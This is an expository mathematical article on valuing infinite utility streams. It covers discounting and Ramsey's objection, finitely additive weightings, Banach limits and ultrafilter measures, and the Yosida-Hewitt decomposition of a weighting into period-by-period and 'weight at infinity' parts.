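# Purely finitely additive measures and the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition in the valuation of infinite utility streams

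## Infinite utility streams and how weights value them

An infinite utility stream is an endless list of numbers, one for each period of time. Welfare economists and philosophers use these lists to compare policies whose effects have no known end. The usual method is to multiply each number by a weight for its period and add the results. Whatever the weights, nearly all of their total falls on some finite stretch of early periods. A purely finitely additive measure instead gives zero weight to each period and weight one to the future as a whole. The Yosida-Hewitt decomposition, which Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt published in 1952, splits any weighting into ordinary period-by-period weights and a purely finitely additive remainder.

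### Streams with no last period

A utility stream is a sequence $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$, where $x_t$ is the utility of period $t$ and period 0 is the present. The meaning of a period depends on the application. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, takes each period to be the lifetime of one generation and lets $x_t$ be that generation's average well-being, with a constant population. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, gives climate policy as a typical case, where regulation may leave people worse off now and raise living standards far in the future. In *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (2026), someone picks an action in every period, without end, and the resulting payoffs form the stream.

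One can use the model without believing that humanity is immortal. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of ending in each period. Its expected life is 100 periods, but it could outlast any date, so a full description of its possible yields needs an entry for every period.

The standard theory uses bounded streams, those for which some number $M$ satisfies $|x_t| \le M$ for every $t$. The size of a bounded stream is its sup norm, $\|x\| = \sup_t |x_t|$, the smallest number that no $|x_t|$ exceeds, and the distance between two streams is $\|x-y\|$. The streams $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$ and $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac23, \tfrac34, \dots)$ both have norm 1, although no entry of the second reaches 1. Two streams are close only if they are uniformly close across all periods. A one-unit difference in period 1,000,000 counts as much as a one-unit difference today, so requiring continuity in the sup norm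 does not build in impatience.

Total utility can be infinite even when each period's utility is bounded. For example, $(1,1,1,\dots)$ and $(2,2,2,\dots)$ both add up to $+\infty$, so a plain sum cannot rank the second above the first. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) keeps the sum but uses the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal elements, in which the second total is exactly twice the first. Weightings instead keep real values and replace the sum with a kind of average.

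### Discounting and Ramsey's objection

The most common average of this kind is the discounted value. Choose a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$V_\delta(x) = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t x_t .$$

This is a weighted sum with weights $w_t = (1-\delta)\delta^t$. The factor $1-\delta$ makes the weights add up to one, so a constant stream $(c,c,c,\dots)$ has value $c$.

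For $\delta = 0.9$ the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The constant stream $(5,5,5,\dots)$ has value 5. The stream $(0,6,6,6,\dots)$, which provides five units less in the first period and one more in every later period, has value $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so it ranks higher. If the gain starts one period later, as in $(0,0,6,6,\dots)$, the value drops to $0.81 \times 6 = 4.86$ and the constant stream ranks higher, even though it provides less utility in every period after the second.

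The periods from $T$ onwards share a total weight of $\delta^T$, which shrinks geometrically as $T$ grows. Nakamura notes that discounting by 1 percent per period leaves utility 100 periods away with about 37 percent of its value. Small changes in $\delta$ greatly change the weight of distant periods. In figures that Lauwers reproduces, one dollar invested today to benefit period 200 must return about 16 dollars if $\delta = 0.9862$, and about 206 dollars if $\delta = 0.9737$.

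In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) made the classic objection to discounting later enjoyments, which is that it is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The objection applies only to discounting utility, which Ramsey distinguished from discounting money. Someone who can lend at interest rate $r$ must be equally pleased with one pound now and $1+r$ pounds in a year, but this doesn't determine how that person weighs enjoyment now against enjoyment later. The entries of a utility stream are already utilities, so the market rate of interest is no reason to discount them.

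To avoid discounting, Ramsey assumed a highest attainable rate of utility, which he called "Bliss", and minimised the total shortfall from it. This shortfall can be finite even when total utility is not. The resulting plans require very high saving. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Much of the case for discounting rests on this severity. Lauwers quotes two replies from later economists. Kenneth Arrow held that equal treatment conflicts with a strong intuition against demanding excessive saving from any one generation. Tjalling Koopmans, who professed an ethical preference for neutrality between generations, judged that denying distant people a permanently higher level of consumption was "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers answers that Arrow's argument assumes a path that never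 declines, and gives an example of one that does. For $n$ generations, people live on 0.1 while a forest grows slightly. The next $n$ generations cut it at full capacity and enjoy 1 each. After that the forest is gone and every generation has 0. The alternative gives every generation 0.25.

If $z = \delta^n$, the plan that exhausts the forest has discounted value $(1-z)(0.1+z)$, which peaks at 0.3025 when $z = 0.45$ and exceeds 0.25 when $z$ is between about 0.22 and 0.68. For every $\delta$ above roughly 0.22, however close to one, there is an $n$ for which $\delta^n$ falls in that range, so a more patient planner waits longer but still exhausts the forest.

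### Why the weights cannot be equal

Adjusting $\delta$ does not solve the problem, and neither does giving every period the same weight, because equal weights on infinitely many periods cannot add up to one. If the common weight is $w > 0$, any $n$ periods have total weight $nw$, which exceeds one when $n > 1/w$. For example, with $w = 0.001$, the first 1,001 periods have total weight 1.001. If $w = 0$, the weights add up to zero.

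Weights that decline more slowly than geometric ones give more weight to the distant future. For example, the weights $w_t = 1/((t+1)(t+2))$ sum to one and leave $1/(T+1)$ for the periods from $T$ onwards. At $T = 99$ that is 1 percent, whereas discounting with $\delta = 0.9$ leaves about 0.003 percent. But the remainder of a convergent series goes to zero, so for any such weights and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a date after which all later periods together weigh less than $\varepsilon$.

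The case $w = 0$ fails only if the weight of the whole future has to equal the sum of infinitely many individual weights. That requirement is a separate assumption, and one can drop it.

### Finite and countable additivity

To drop it one has to assign weights to sets of periods and not just to single periods. Let $\mu(A)$ be the weight of a set $A$ of periods, where $A$ may be any subset of $\mathbb{N} = \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}$: the even periods, say, or everything after period 100. The function $\mu$ is *finitely additive* if

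$$\mu(A \cup B) = \mu(A) + \mu(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \text{ and } B \text{ are disjoint.}$$

It is *countably additive* if the same holds for infinite sequences of sets, so that $\mu(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots) = \sum_i \mu(A_i)$ whenever no two of the sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$ overlap. A *weighting* is a non-negative, finitely additive $\mu$ with $\mu(\mathbb{N}) = 1$. Other names for this kind of object include "charge", used in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, and "discount structure", used by Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*.

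Finite additivity implies half of countable additivity, namely that the union of countably many disjoint sets weighs at least as much as the sum of their weights. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be disjoint sets with union $A$. The first $n$ of them have total weight $\mu(A_1) + \dots + \mu(A_n)$, which cannot exceed $\mu(A)$ because $\mu$ is never negative. Letting $n$ grow gives $\sum_i \mu(A_i) \le \mu(A)$. For single periods, the inequality is $\sum_t \mu(\{t\}) \le 1$, and the sum can take any value from zero to one.

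### Integrating a stream against a weighting

The value of a stream $x$ under a weighting $\mu$ is the integral $\int x \, d\mu$. The sum $\sum_t x_t\, \mu(\{t\})$ cannot replace the integral in this definition, because the masses of the single periods may add up to less than the total mass.

The integral is defined first for streams that take only finitely many different values $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$. If $A_i$ is the set of periods with value $\alpha_i$, the integral is $\sum_i \alpha_i\, \mu(A_i)$. For $(3,1,3,1,\dots)$, this is three times the weight of the even periods plus the weight of the odd ones. The sum involves only finitely many sets, so the definition requires only finite additivity.

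In *On Bounded Linear Functional Operations*, Hildebrandt (1934) integrates a general bounded stream by dividing the range of utilities rather than time. If all the $x_t$ lie between $a$ and $b$, that interval is divided into $n$ bands of equal width, and the periods are grouped by the band in which their utility falls. Replacing each utility with the bottom of its band produces a stream with finitely many values that is within $(b-a)/n$ of $x$ in every period. The integral of this stream is a lower estimate. Rounding up instead gives an upper estimate, and because $\mu$ has total mass one, the two estimates differ by exactly $(b-a)/n$. As $n$ grows, both converge to $\int x\, d\mu$.

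If utilities lie between 0 and 1, we can divide that range into a hundred equal bands. The weight of the set of periods whose utilities fall in each band then determines the stream's value to within 0.01. With ten bands, the stream $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac23, \tfrac34, \dots)$ has periods 0 to 8 in the lower bands and every period from 9 onwards in the top one. A weighting that gives zero to each single period also gives zero to any finite set of periods, so all of its weight is in the top band. This holds however fine the bands are, so the integral is 1, the limit of the stream.

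The value assigned to $x$ does not depend on the choice of bands. If $a$ and $a'$ are two streams with finitely many values, then $|\int a\, d\mu - \int a'\, d\mu| \le \|a - a'\|$. The lecture notes *The Kantorovitch Representation Theorem for the Dual of L∞(X, µ)* use an inequality of this kind to prove that the integrals have the same limit for any two sequences of such streams converging uniformly to $x$.

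Uniform convergence is essential. If every term of $(1,1,1,\dots)$ after period $T$ is replaced with zero, the truncated stream agrees with the original for longer as $T$ increases, but the sup distance between them is always 1. The truncated stream has value $\mu(\{0,\dots,T\})$, which need not approach 1. The familiar sum of $x_t\, \mu(\{t\})$ over all periods therefore gives the correct value for every bounded stream only when $\mu$ is countably additive.

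In other respects the integral behaves like an average. It is linear, lies between the infimum and supremum of the stream, and rises by at least $\varepsilon$ when utility rises by at least $\varepsilon$ in every period.

Hildebrandt also described the integral as a limit of sums with ordinary weights. If we split $\mathbb{N}$ into finitely many sets and assign the whole mass of each set to its first period, we get weights on finitely many periods. The weighted sums approach the integral as the partition gets finer. A sequence of partitions is enough for any one stream, but covering all bounded streams at once generally requires a limit over the whole system of partitions.

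### Every continuous linear valuation is an integral

One can also start with a valuation and derive the weighting from it. A linear functional $L$ assigns a real number to each stream so that $L(ax + by) = aL(x) + bL(y)$, and it is continuous if some constant $k$ exists with $|L(x)| \le k\|x\|$ for all $x$. The set of all continuous linear functionals is the *dual space* of the bounded sequences. Hildebrandt proved that it consists exactly of the integrals against bounded finitely additive measures on $\mathbb{N}$. The space of these measures is called $ba(\mathbb{N})$, for "bounded additive". Its members may take negative values, as the difference of two weightings can. In that case, one integrates against the positive and negative parts separately and subtracts.

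To prove this, let $1_A$ be the stream with 1 in the periods of $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and set $\mu(A) = L(1_A)$. For disjoint sets $A$ and $B$, $1_{A \cup B} = 1_A + 1_B$, so linearity makes $\mu$ finitely additive, and continuity makes it bounded. By linearity, $L$ and the integral agree on every stream with finitely many values. Every bounded stream is a sup-norm limit of such streams, and $L$ and the integral are both continuous, so they agree on all bounded streams. The smallest possible $k$ equals the total variation of $\mu$, which is the supremum of $|\mu(E_1)| + \dots + |\mu(E_n)|$ over finite collections of disjoint sets.

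The useful case for valuing streams is a linear functional that is non-negative on non-negative streams and has value 1 on $(1,1,1,\dots)$. Such a functional is automatically continuous, since every $x_t$ lies between $-\|x\|$ and $\|x\|$, and its measure $\mu$ is a weighting. Linearity is a more demanding assumption than the other two conditions. For example, valuing a stream by its worst period is not linear, because $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ and $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ each score 0 while their sum scores 1. Even with linearity, these conditions do not guarantee that $\mu$ is countably additive.

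The countably additive members of $ba(\mathbb{N})$ correspond to absolutely summable sequences of weights, that is, sequences $(a_t)$ with $\sum_t |a_t| < \infty$, through the formula $\mu(A) = \sum_{t \in A} a_t$. Schermerhorn (2023), in *The dual space of ℓ∞*, proves this for non-negative measures by setting $a_t = \mu(\{t\})$. Any set of periods is a countable union of single periods, so countable additivity determines $\mu$ from the $a_t$. The result extends to measures with negative values because each is the difference of two non-negative countably additive measures. Their weights must be absolutely summable, not just have a convergent sum. The series $1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \dots$ converges, but its positive terms add up to infinity, so the even periods would have infinite weight. When $\mu$ is countably additive, the integral reduces to $\sum_t a_t x_t$, and the discounted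 value is the case $a_t = (1-\delta)\delta^t$.

Summable sequences do not fill the dual space. Schermerhorn shows that the two spaces are not even homeomorphic, meaning that no one-to-one matching between them is continuous in both directions. Hildebrandt had already pointed to the simplest example of a valuation that summable weights cannot reproduce, the rule that values each convergent stream by its limit. A stream with a single non-zero entry has limit 0, so any weights $a_t$ that reproduced the rule would all have to be zero. They would then value $(1,1,1,\dots)$ at 0, but its limit is 1.

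## How each period can have zero weight while the whole future has weight one

The rule that values each convergent stream by its limit gives zero weight to every period, but it assigns no value to streams without a limit, such as $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$. Suppose one could extend the rule to all bounded streams while keeping it linear, and non-negative on non-negative streams. By Hildebrandt's theorem, the extension would be an integral against a weighting that gives zero to each period and one to $\mathbb{N}$.

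Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, names the Hahn-Banach theorem and a free ultrafilter as two usual ways to obtain such a weighting. Both rely on the axiom of choice, so they prove that such weightings exist without giving a formula for one.

### Extending the limit with the Hahn-Banach theorem

The Hahn-Banach theorem concerns a linear functional $f$ on a subspace $C$ of a linear space $B$, and a function $p$ on $B$ that is sublinear, meaning that $p(x+y) \le p(x) + p(y)$ and $p(ax) = a\,p(x)$ for $a > 0$. If $f(x) \le p(x)$ for every $x$ in $C$, then $f$ has a linear extension to $B$ that never exceeds $p$.

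Here $B$ is the space of bounded streams, $C$ the convergent ones, and $f$ the ordinary limit. For $p$, take the limsup, which is the largest number that the entries of a stream come arbitrarily close to infinitely often. The liminf is the smallest such number. For $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ they are 1 and 0. The limsup is sublinear because two streams may peak in different periods, so the limsup of their sum is at most the sum of their limsups. On convergent streams it equals the limit. The theorem therefore provides a linear $L$ on all bounded streams that agrees with the limit wherever there is one and satisfies $L(x) \le \limsup x$. Since $L(x) = -L(-x) \ge -\limsup(-x) = \liminf x$, it follows that

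$$\liminf_t x_t \;\le\; L(x) \;\le\; \limsup_t x_t .$$

A non-negative stream has a non-negative liminf, so $L$ is non-negative on it. Also, $L(1,1,1,\dots) = 1$, so $\mu(A) = L(1_A)$ defines a weighting. If $A$ is a finite set of periods, $1_A$ is zero from some date onwards, so its limit is zero and $\mu(A) = 0$.

The proof of the theorem adds one stream at a time. Suppose $y$ lies outside $C$ and one wants to give it the value $c$. Linearity then forces the value $f(x) + ac$ on every stream $x + ay$. These values stay below $p$ if, for all $x$ and $x'$ in $C$,

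$$f(x') - p(x'-y) \;\le\; c \;\le\; p(x+y) - f(x).$$

Some $c$ always meets this condition. Since $f(x) + f(x') = f(x+x') \le p(x+x') \le p(x+y) + p(x'-y)$, no lower bound on $c$ exceeds any upper bound. Sucheston (1967) points out in *Banach Limits* that the extension may begin with any $c$ that meets the condition.

For $y = (1,0,1,0,\dots)$, adding a convergent stream $x$ raises the limsup by exactly $\lim x$, so the upper bound on the value of $y$ is 1 for every $x$. Similarly, the lower bound is always 0, so $y$ can have any value $c$ from 0 to 1. If $c = 0.3$, then $(0,1,0,1,\dots) = (1,1,1,\dots) - y$ must have value 0.7, and $(3,1,3,1,\dots) = (1,1,1,\dots) + 2y$ must have value $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$.

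Early choices also restrict later ones. A stream that has utility 1 in periods 0, 4, 8 and so on could have been given any value from 0 to 1 if it had been valued first. Now its value can be at most 0.3, because it never exceeds $y$ in any period. No sequence of such steps reaches every bounded stream, so the proof uses the axiom of choice to extend the valuation to all of them.

Nakamura starts from a larger subspace, the bounded streams that have a Cesàro average (the limit of the average of the first $T$ entries as $T$ grows), and extends that average by the same theorem. The alternating stream is in this subspace and has average 1/2, so every extension gives it that value.

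### Sorting sets of periods into big and small

The second construction uses a free ultrafilter, which Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, explains as a way of sorting all sets of periods into "big" and "small". Every set with only one period is small. Any subset of a small set is small, and so is the union of finitely many small sets. A set is big exactly when its complement is small.

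Leinster (2012), in *Where Do Ultrafilters Come From?*, gives a shorter definition of an ultrafilter, under which exactly one part is big however one divides $\mathbb{N}$ into finitely many disjoint parts. This also allows trivial cases, such as calling a set big exactly when it contains period 7. Requiring the ultrafilter to be free excludes these cases.

Let $\mu(A) = 1$ if $A$ is big and $\mu(A) = 0$ if it is small. To check finite additivity, take disjoint sets $A$ and $B$. They cannot both be big, since $B$ lies inside the complement of $A$. If one is big, so is their union, and $1 = 1 + 0$. If both are small, the union is small, and $0 = 0 + 0$. According to Lauwers's *The uniform distributions puzzle* (2009), R. B. Deal and colleagues used this measure in 1963. Every weighting that takes only the values 0 and 1 comes from an ultrafilter in this way, and *Applications of Ultrafilters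 in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) proves that the match is one to one.

It remains to show that a free ultrafilter exists. Tserunyan's *Topics in Logic and Applications* starts by calling a set big if it leaves out only finitely many elements. Finite sets are then small, but an infinite set with an infinite complement, such as the set of even periods, is neither big nor small. If $A$ is one of these undecided sets, we can declare it big, along with every set that contains the overlap of $A$ with a set that is already big. This would cause a contradiction only if $A$ had no overlap with some big set $B$. But then $B$ would lie inside the complement of $A$, so the complement would already be big and $A$ would not have been undecided.

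If the set of even periods is big, the set of odd periods is small, but the set of multiples of four could be either. Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, guarantees a sorting that classifies every set of periods as big or small.

We can value a stream with utilities between 0 and 1 by repeatedly halving that range. Either the periods with utility below 1/2 form a big set or the rest do, but not both. We keep the half whose periods form the big set and halve it again. After ten steps the remaining interval is 1/1024 wide, and all of $\mu$'s weight is on periods whose utility lies inside it. The intervals shrink to one number, the *ultrafilter limit* of the stream, which is $\int x\,d\mu$.

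### Only the tail matters

Both constructions produce weightings with $\mu(\{t\}) = 0$ for every period $t$. A weighting on $\mathbb{N}$ has this property exactly when it is purely finitely additive, and four facts follow from it alone.

*Finite sets.* A set of $n$ periods has weight $0 + \dots + 0$ with $n$ terms, which is zero.

If $x$ and $x'$ differ only on a finite set $F$, and by at most $M$ there, their values differ by at most $M\mu(F) = 0$. For example, a stream with utility $-1000$ for the first million periods and 1 in every later period has value 1, and would still have value 1 if the first stretch lasted a billion periods.

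For every $\varepsilon > 0$, all but finitely many entries of $x$ lie between $\liminf x - \varepsilon$ and $\limsup x + \varepsilon$. Moving the exceptions into that range doesn't change the value of $x$, so the value lies in that range too. Since this holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the value lies between $\liminf x$ and $\limsup x$.

If $x$ converges, its liminf and limsup both equal its limit, so its value is that limit. The stream $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots)$ therefore has value 0, the same as $(0,0,0,\dots)$, although it has higher utility in every period.

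The range result also shows that the Hahn-Banach construction yields all of these weightings, since each extends the limit and never exceeds the limsup.

Leonetti and Orhan (2025), in *On generalized limits and ultrafilters*, prove that the values in the range that occur as limits of $x$ over free ultrafilters are exactly the cluster points of $x$. A number $\eta$ is a *cluster point* of $x$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, infinitely many entries lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$. Every ultrafilter limit is a cluster point because big sets are always infinite. Conversely, if $\eta$ is a cluster point, then for each $\varepsilon$ the set of periods with utility within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$ is infinite, and these sets shrink as $\varepsilon$ does. One can therefore declare all of them big at the outset and then complete the sorting to get $\eta$ as the limit.

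The liminf and limsup of a stream are cluster points, so each is the value that some ultrafilter measure gives the stream. If $\mu$ gives the limsup and $\nu$ the liminf, the mixture $a\mu + (1-a)\nu$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, also puts zero weight on each period, and varying $a$ produces every value in between. The values that such weightings give the stream therefore fill the closed interval from liminf to limsup. They are all equal only if that interval is a single point, which means that the stream converges.

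### Why the zeros need not add up to zero

A finitely additive measure $\mu$ can give each period weight zero and still have $\mu(\mathbb{N}) = 1$. Finite additivity implies that $\mu(\{0,\dots,n\}) = 0$ for every $n$, but it doesn't imply that $\mu(\mathbb{N}) = 0$, because $\mathbb{N}$ is infinite. Countable additivity would imply this, since $\mathbb{N}$ is the union of the single periods and its weight would be the sum of their weights, which is zero.

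Finiteness follows the same pattern without contradiction. The union of any finite number of finite sets is finite, but the union of all the single periods is infinite.

Giving each period zero weight and the whole future weight one violates countable additivity, because the periods form a sequence and their weights sum to zero. Length is a limited analogy because it is countably additive, even though each point of the interval from 0 to 1 has length zero and the interval has length one. This is possible because the interval has uncountably many points, so no sequence lists them all.

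Vovk uses the same kind of measure to make sense of a remark by Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 book set out the standard axioms of probability. Kolmogorov wrote that an event of probability zero, though practically impossible on one trial, might still occur in a long enough series of trials. This is false under countable additivity, because the probability that the event ever occurs is at most a sum of zeros. Vovk constructs a finitely additive probability under which it is true. Suppose the event occurs exactly once, at trial $k$, and let the probability that $k$ belongs to a set be 1 if the set is in a fixed free ultrafilter and 0 otherwise. Then the event has probability zero at each trial but is certain to occur at some trial. Although $k$ is finite, it exceeds any given $n$ with probability one.

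The forecasts for any fixed number of trials are the same as those of someone who is sure the event will never happen. The two beliefs differ only about the infinite series as a whole. Similarly, a purely finitely additive weighting gives every bounded stretch of time zero weight and differs from the zero measure only on infinite sets of periods.

### The failure of monotone convergence

Let $x^n$ be the stream that gives utility 1 in periods 0 to $n$ and 0 afterwards. As $n$ grows, these streams rise period by period to $(1,1,1,\dots)$. Their discounted value, $1 - \delta^{n+1}$, converges to 1, the value of the limiting stream. For $\delta = 0.9$, it is about 0.65 when the first ten periods have utility 1 and 0.995 when the first fifty do. By the monotone convergence theorem, if non-negative streams rise to a bounded stream in every period, their values under any countably additive measure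 rise to the value of that stream.

When each period has weight zero, every $x^n$ is worth 0, but the stream they rise to is worth 1. Adding any finite number of good generations leaves the value unchanged, yet an endless succession of them has the greatest value possible for utilities between 0 and 1. In the reverse case, a stream with utility 0 before period $n$ and 1 from then on is worth 1 for every $n$. As $n$ grows, the utility in any given period eventually drops to 0 and stays there, so these streams fall to $(0,0,0,\dots)$, which is worth 0.

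Uniform convergence would rule this out, but the streams $x^n$ do not converge uniformly. An argument that uses these weightings therefore needs more than period-by-period convergence to justify exchanging a limit with an integral. Dominated convergence does not justify it either, because the streams in the example all lie between 0 and 1 and the exchange still fails.

Theorems that depend on such exchanges can also fail. In *The pointwise ergodic theorem on finitely additive spaces*, Neri (2025) mentions the strong law of large numbers and the martingale convergence theorem, and gives a counterexample to the usual ergodic theorem. That theorem says that averages taken along repeated applications of a measure-preserving map converge from almost every starting point. Neri takes a shift-invariant finitely additive measure on the integers and a set $A$ of positive integers whose long-run frequency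 does not converge. The averages are then the shares of the next $n$ dates that belong to $A$, and they have no limit as $n$ grows, whatever the starting date.

A weaker form of convergence still holds. For any tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$, Neri finds an $N$ such that, for every $k$, the averages numbered $N$ to $N+k$ stay within $\varepsilon$ of one another except on a set of measure less than $\lambda$. Finite additivity is enough because the claim for each $k$ involves only finitely many averages. With countable additivity, one could let $k$ go to infinity inside the measure and recover ordinary convergence.

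### Valuing the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The value of $y = (1,0,1,0,\dots)$ is the weight of the even periods. Under an ultrafilter, either the even periods or the odd periods form a big set, so its measure gives one half of the generations weight 1 and the other half weight 0. If the even periods are big, $y$ is worth 1 and $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ is worth 0. If the odd periods are big, these values are reversed. Leinster describes a related voting system, in which each member of a set votes for one of finitely many options and the winner is the option whose supporters form a big set under an ultrafilter. Leinster calls this system "always unfair".

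Shift-invariant weightings, called Banach limits, must give $y$ the value $1/2$. Dropping the first period of $y$ gives $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$, which is $(1,1,1,\dots) - y$. If the value $c$ of $y$ does not change under the shift, then $c = 1 - c$, so $c = 1/2$. A measure obtained directly from an ultrafilter gives $y$ the value 0 or 1, so it cannot be shift-invariant. The Hahn-Banach construction with limsup as its bound does not guarantee invariance either, as Sucheston remarks, and the choice $c = 0.3$ made above violates it. Sucheston instead uses a bound based on averages over blocks of consecutive periods, which forces every extension to be invariant.

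An ultrafilter can still produce the value 1/2 when applied to frequencies. For a set $A$, compute the fraction of the first $n$ periods in $A$, and let $\mu(A)$ be the ultrafilter limit of these fractions as $n$ grows. A single period contributes at most $1/n$, so its weight is zero. The even periods have weight 1/2, whichever free ultrafilter one uses. The weights of some other sets depend on the ultrafilter. In the 2010 paper, Lauwers considers the numbers whose first digit is 1. Their frequency is close to 1/9 just before each power of ten and rises to about 5/9 by the time the leading digit changes to 2, so the set's weight can be anything from 1/9 to 5/9.

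If a weighting need not be shift-invariant or match long-run frequencies, it can give $y$ any value from 0 to 1. A weighted average of two ultrafilter measures gives $y$ the value $a$ when it puts weight $a$ on a measure that assigns one to the set of even periods and $1-a$ on a measure that assigns one to the set of odd periods. The choice of weighting can reverse a ranking. For example, the weighting with $c = 0.3$ ranks a constant stream of 0.4 above $y$, but every shift-invariant weighting ranks $y$ higher.

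Leonetti and Orhan prove that for every weighting in this class there is another at the greatest possible distance from it. This follows from a counting argument. There is an uncountable collection of infinite sets of periods, any two of which share only finitely many periods. These overlaps have weight zero and the total weight is one, so for each $n$ at most $n$ of the sets can weigh more than $1/n$. Only countably many can have positive weight, so some infinite set $A$ in the collection has weight zero. Some free ultrafilter contains $A$, and its measure gives $A$ weight one. The stream with utility 1 in the periods of $A$ and 0 in all others therefore has value 0 under the original weighting and 1 under the ultrafilter measure.

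## Splitting a weighting in two: the Yosida-Hewitt decomposition

Discounting puts all of its weight on individual periods, while the weightings built from the Hahn-Banach theorem or a free ultrafilter put none there. A weighting can also lie between these cases. For example, the masses of individual periods might add up to 0.6, and the other 0.4 would then belong to infinite sets of periods but to no single period in them. Yosida and Hewitt (1952) proved in *Finitely additive measures* that every weighting splits into these two parts in exactly one way.

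### The definition and the theorem

The general theorem concerns a set $X$ and a σ-algebra on $X$, a family of subsets closed under complements and countable unions. For utility streams, $X$ is $\mathbb{N}$ and the σ-algebra contains every set of periods.

A non-negative finitely additive measure $\mu$ is *purely finitely additive* if the only countably additive measure $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma(A) \le \mu(A)$ for every $A$ is zero. The word "purely" is needed because countably additive measures are also finitely additive. An equal mixture of a discounting measure and an ultrafilter measure is not countably additive, but it isn't purely finitely additive either, since half the discounting measure lies below it.

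The theorem, as restated by Toland (2018), in *Localizing Weak Convergence in $L_{\infty}$*, is that every bounded finitely additive measure has exactly one expression of the form

$$\mu = \mu_c + \mu_p,$$

with $\mu_c$ countably additive and $\mu_p$ purely finitely additive. If $\mu$ is non-negative, so are both parts. A measure with some negative values counts as purely finitely additive if its positive and negative parts both are. This allows economists to apply the theorem to price systems as well as to weightings.

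### Why single periods settle the matter on $\mathbb{N}$

The definition involves every countably additive measure below $\mu$, but on $\mathbb{N}$ it is enough to check single periods. A weighting $\mu$ is purely finitely additive exactly when $\mu(\{t\}) = 0$ for every period $t$.

Suppose $\mu$ gives some period $t$ mass $m > 0$. Let $\gamma(A) = m$ if $A$ contains $t$, and $\gamma(A) = 0$ otherwise. Then $\gamma$ is countably additive, because at most one set in a disjoint sequence contains $t$. Also, $\gamma \leq \mu$, because $\mu(A) \geq m$ for any set $A$ containing $t$. So $\mu$ is not purely finitely additive.

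For the converse, suppose every period has mass zero under $\mu$, and let $\gamma$ be a countably additive measure with $0 \le \gamma \le \mu$. Then $\gamma(\{t\}) = 0$ for every period $t$. Every set $A$ of periods is a countable union of single periods, so $\gamma(A)$ is a sum of zeros, and $\gamma$ is the zero measure.

The converse relies on $\mathbb{N}$ being countable, and it fails when time is continuous.

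### The recipe

To split a weighting on $\mathbb{N}$, read off the mass of each period, add these masses over a set to get the countably additive part, and subtract:

$$\mu_c(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \mu(\{t\}), \qquad \mu_p(A) = \mu(A) - \mu_c(A).$$

The remainder $\mu_p$ is never negative, because finite additivity ensures that the masses of the periods in $A$ add up to at most $\mu(A)$. It is finitely additive because it is the difference of two finitely additive measures, and it is purely finitely additive because it gives each period mass $\mu(\{t\}) - \mu(\{t\}) = 0$.

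This split is unique. Suppose $\mu = \gamma + \pi$, with $\gamma$ countably additive and $\pi$ purely finitely additive. Since $\pi$ assigns zero to every period, $\gamma(\{t\}) = \mu(\{t\})$ for every $t$. A countably additive measure on $\mathbb{N}$ is determined by its values on single periods, so $\gamma = \mu_c$, and hence $\pi = \mu_p$.

The value of a stream splits in the same way:

$$\int x \, d\mu = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mu(\{t\})\, x_t + \int x \, d\mu_p .$$

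The sum is an ordinary weighted total of dated utilities. Changing finitely many entries of $x$ leaves the last term as it was.

### The weight at infinity

The *weight at infinity* $\lambda$ is the total mass of the purely finitely additive part:

$$\lambda = \mu_p(\mathbb{N}) = 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mu(\{t\}).$$

One can also find $\lambda$ from the weight of the periods from $n$ onwards. These periods are what remains of $\mathbb{N}$ after removing the first $n$, so

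$$\mu(\{n, n+1, \dots\}) = 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \mu(\{t\}) \;\longrightarrow\; \lambda \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The tail weights decrease towards $\lambda$, and $\mu$ is countably additive exactly when they decrease to zero. If $0 < \lambda < 1$, dividing each part by its mass gives two weightings, $\nu = \mu_c/(1-\lambda)$ and $\pi = \mu_p/\lambda$, and

$$\mu = (1-\lambda)\,\nu + \lambda\,\pi .$$

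The same limit isolates the part of a stream $x$'s value that comes from infinity, even if we know only the score the valuation gives each stream. We replace the first $n$ entries of $x$ with zeros and value the resulting stream, which gives $\sum_{t \ge n} \mu(\{t\})\,x_t + \int x\,d\mu_p$. The sum tends to zero as $n$ grows, leaving $\int x\,d\mu_p$. This term lies between $\lambda \liminf x$ and $\lambda \limsup x$, so it equals $\lambda \lim x$ if $x$ converges.

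Let $A_1 \supset A_2 \supset \dots$ be sets of periods with no period common to all of them. Then $\mu_c(A_n)$ goes to zero and $\mu_p(A_n)$ is at most $\lambda$, so the limit of $\mu(A_n)$ is at most $\lambda$, which is the limit for the tails. Monotone continuity, an axiom on preferences, requires the effect of changes on such sets to go to zero, which rules out a positive $\lambda$.

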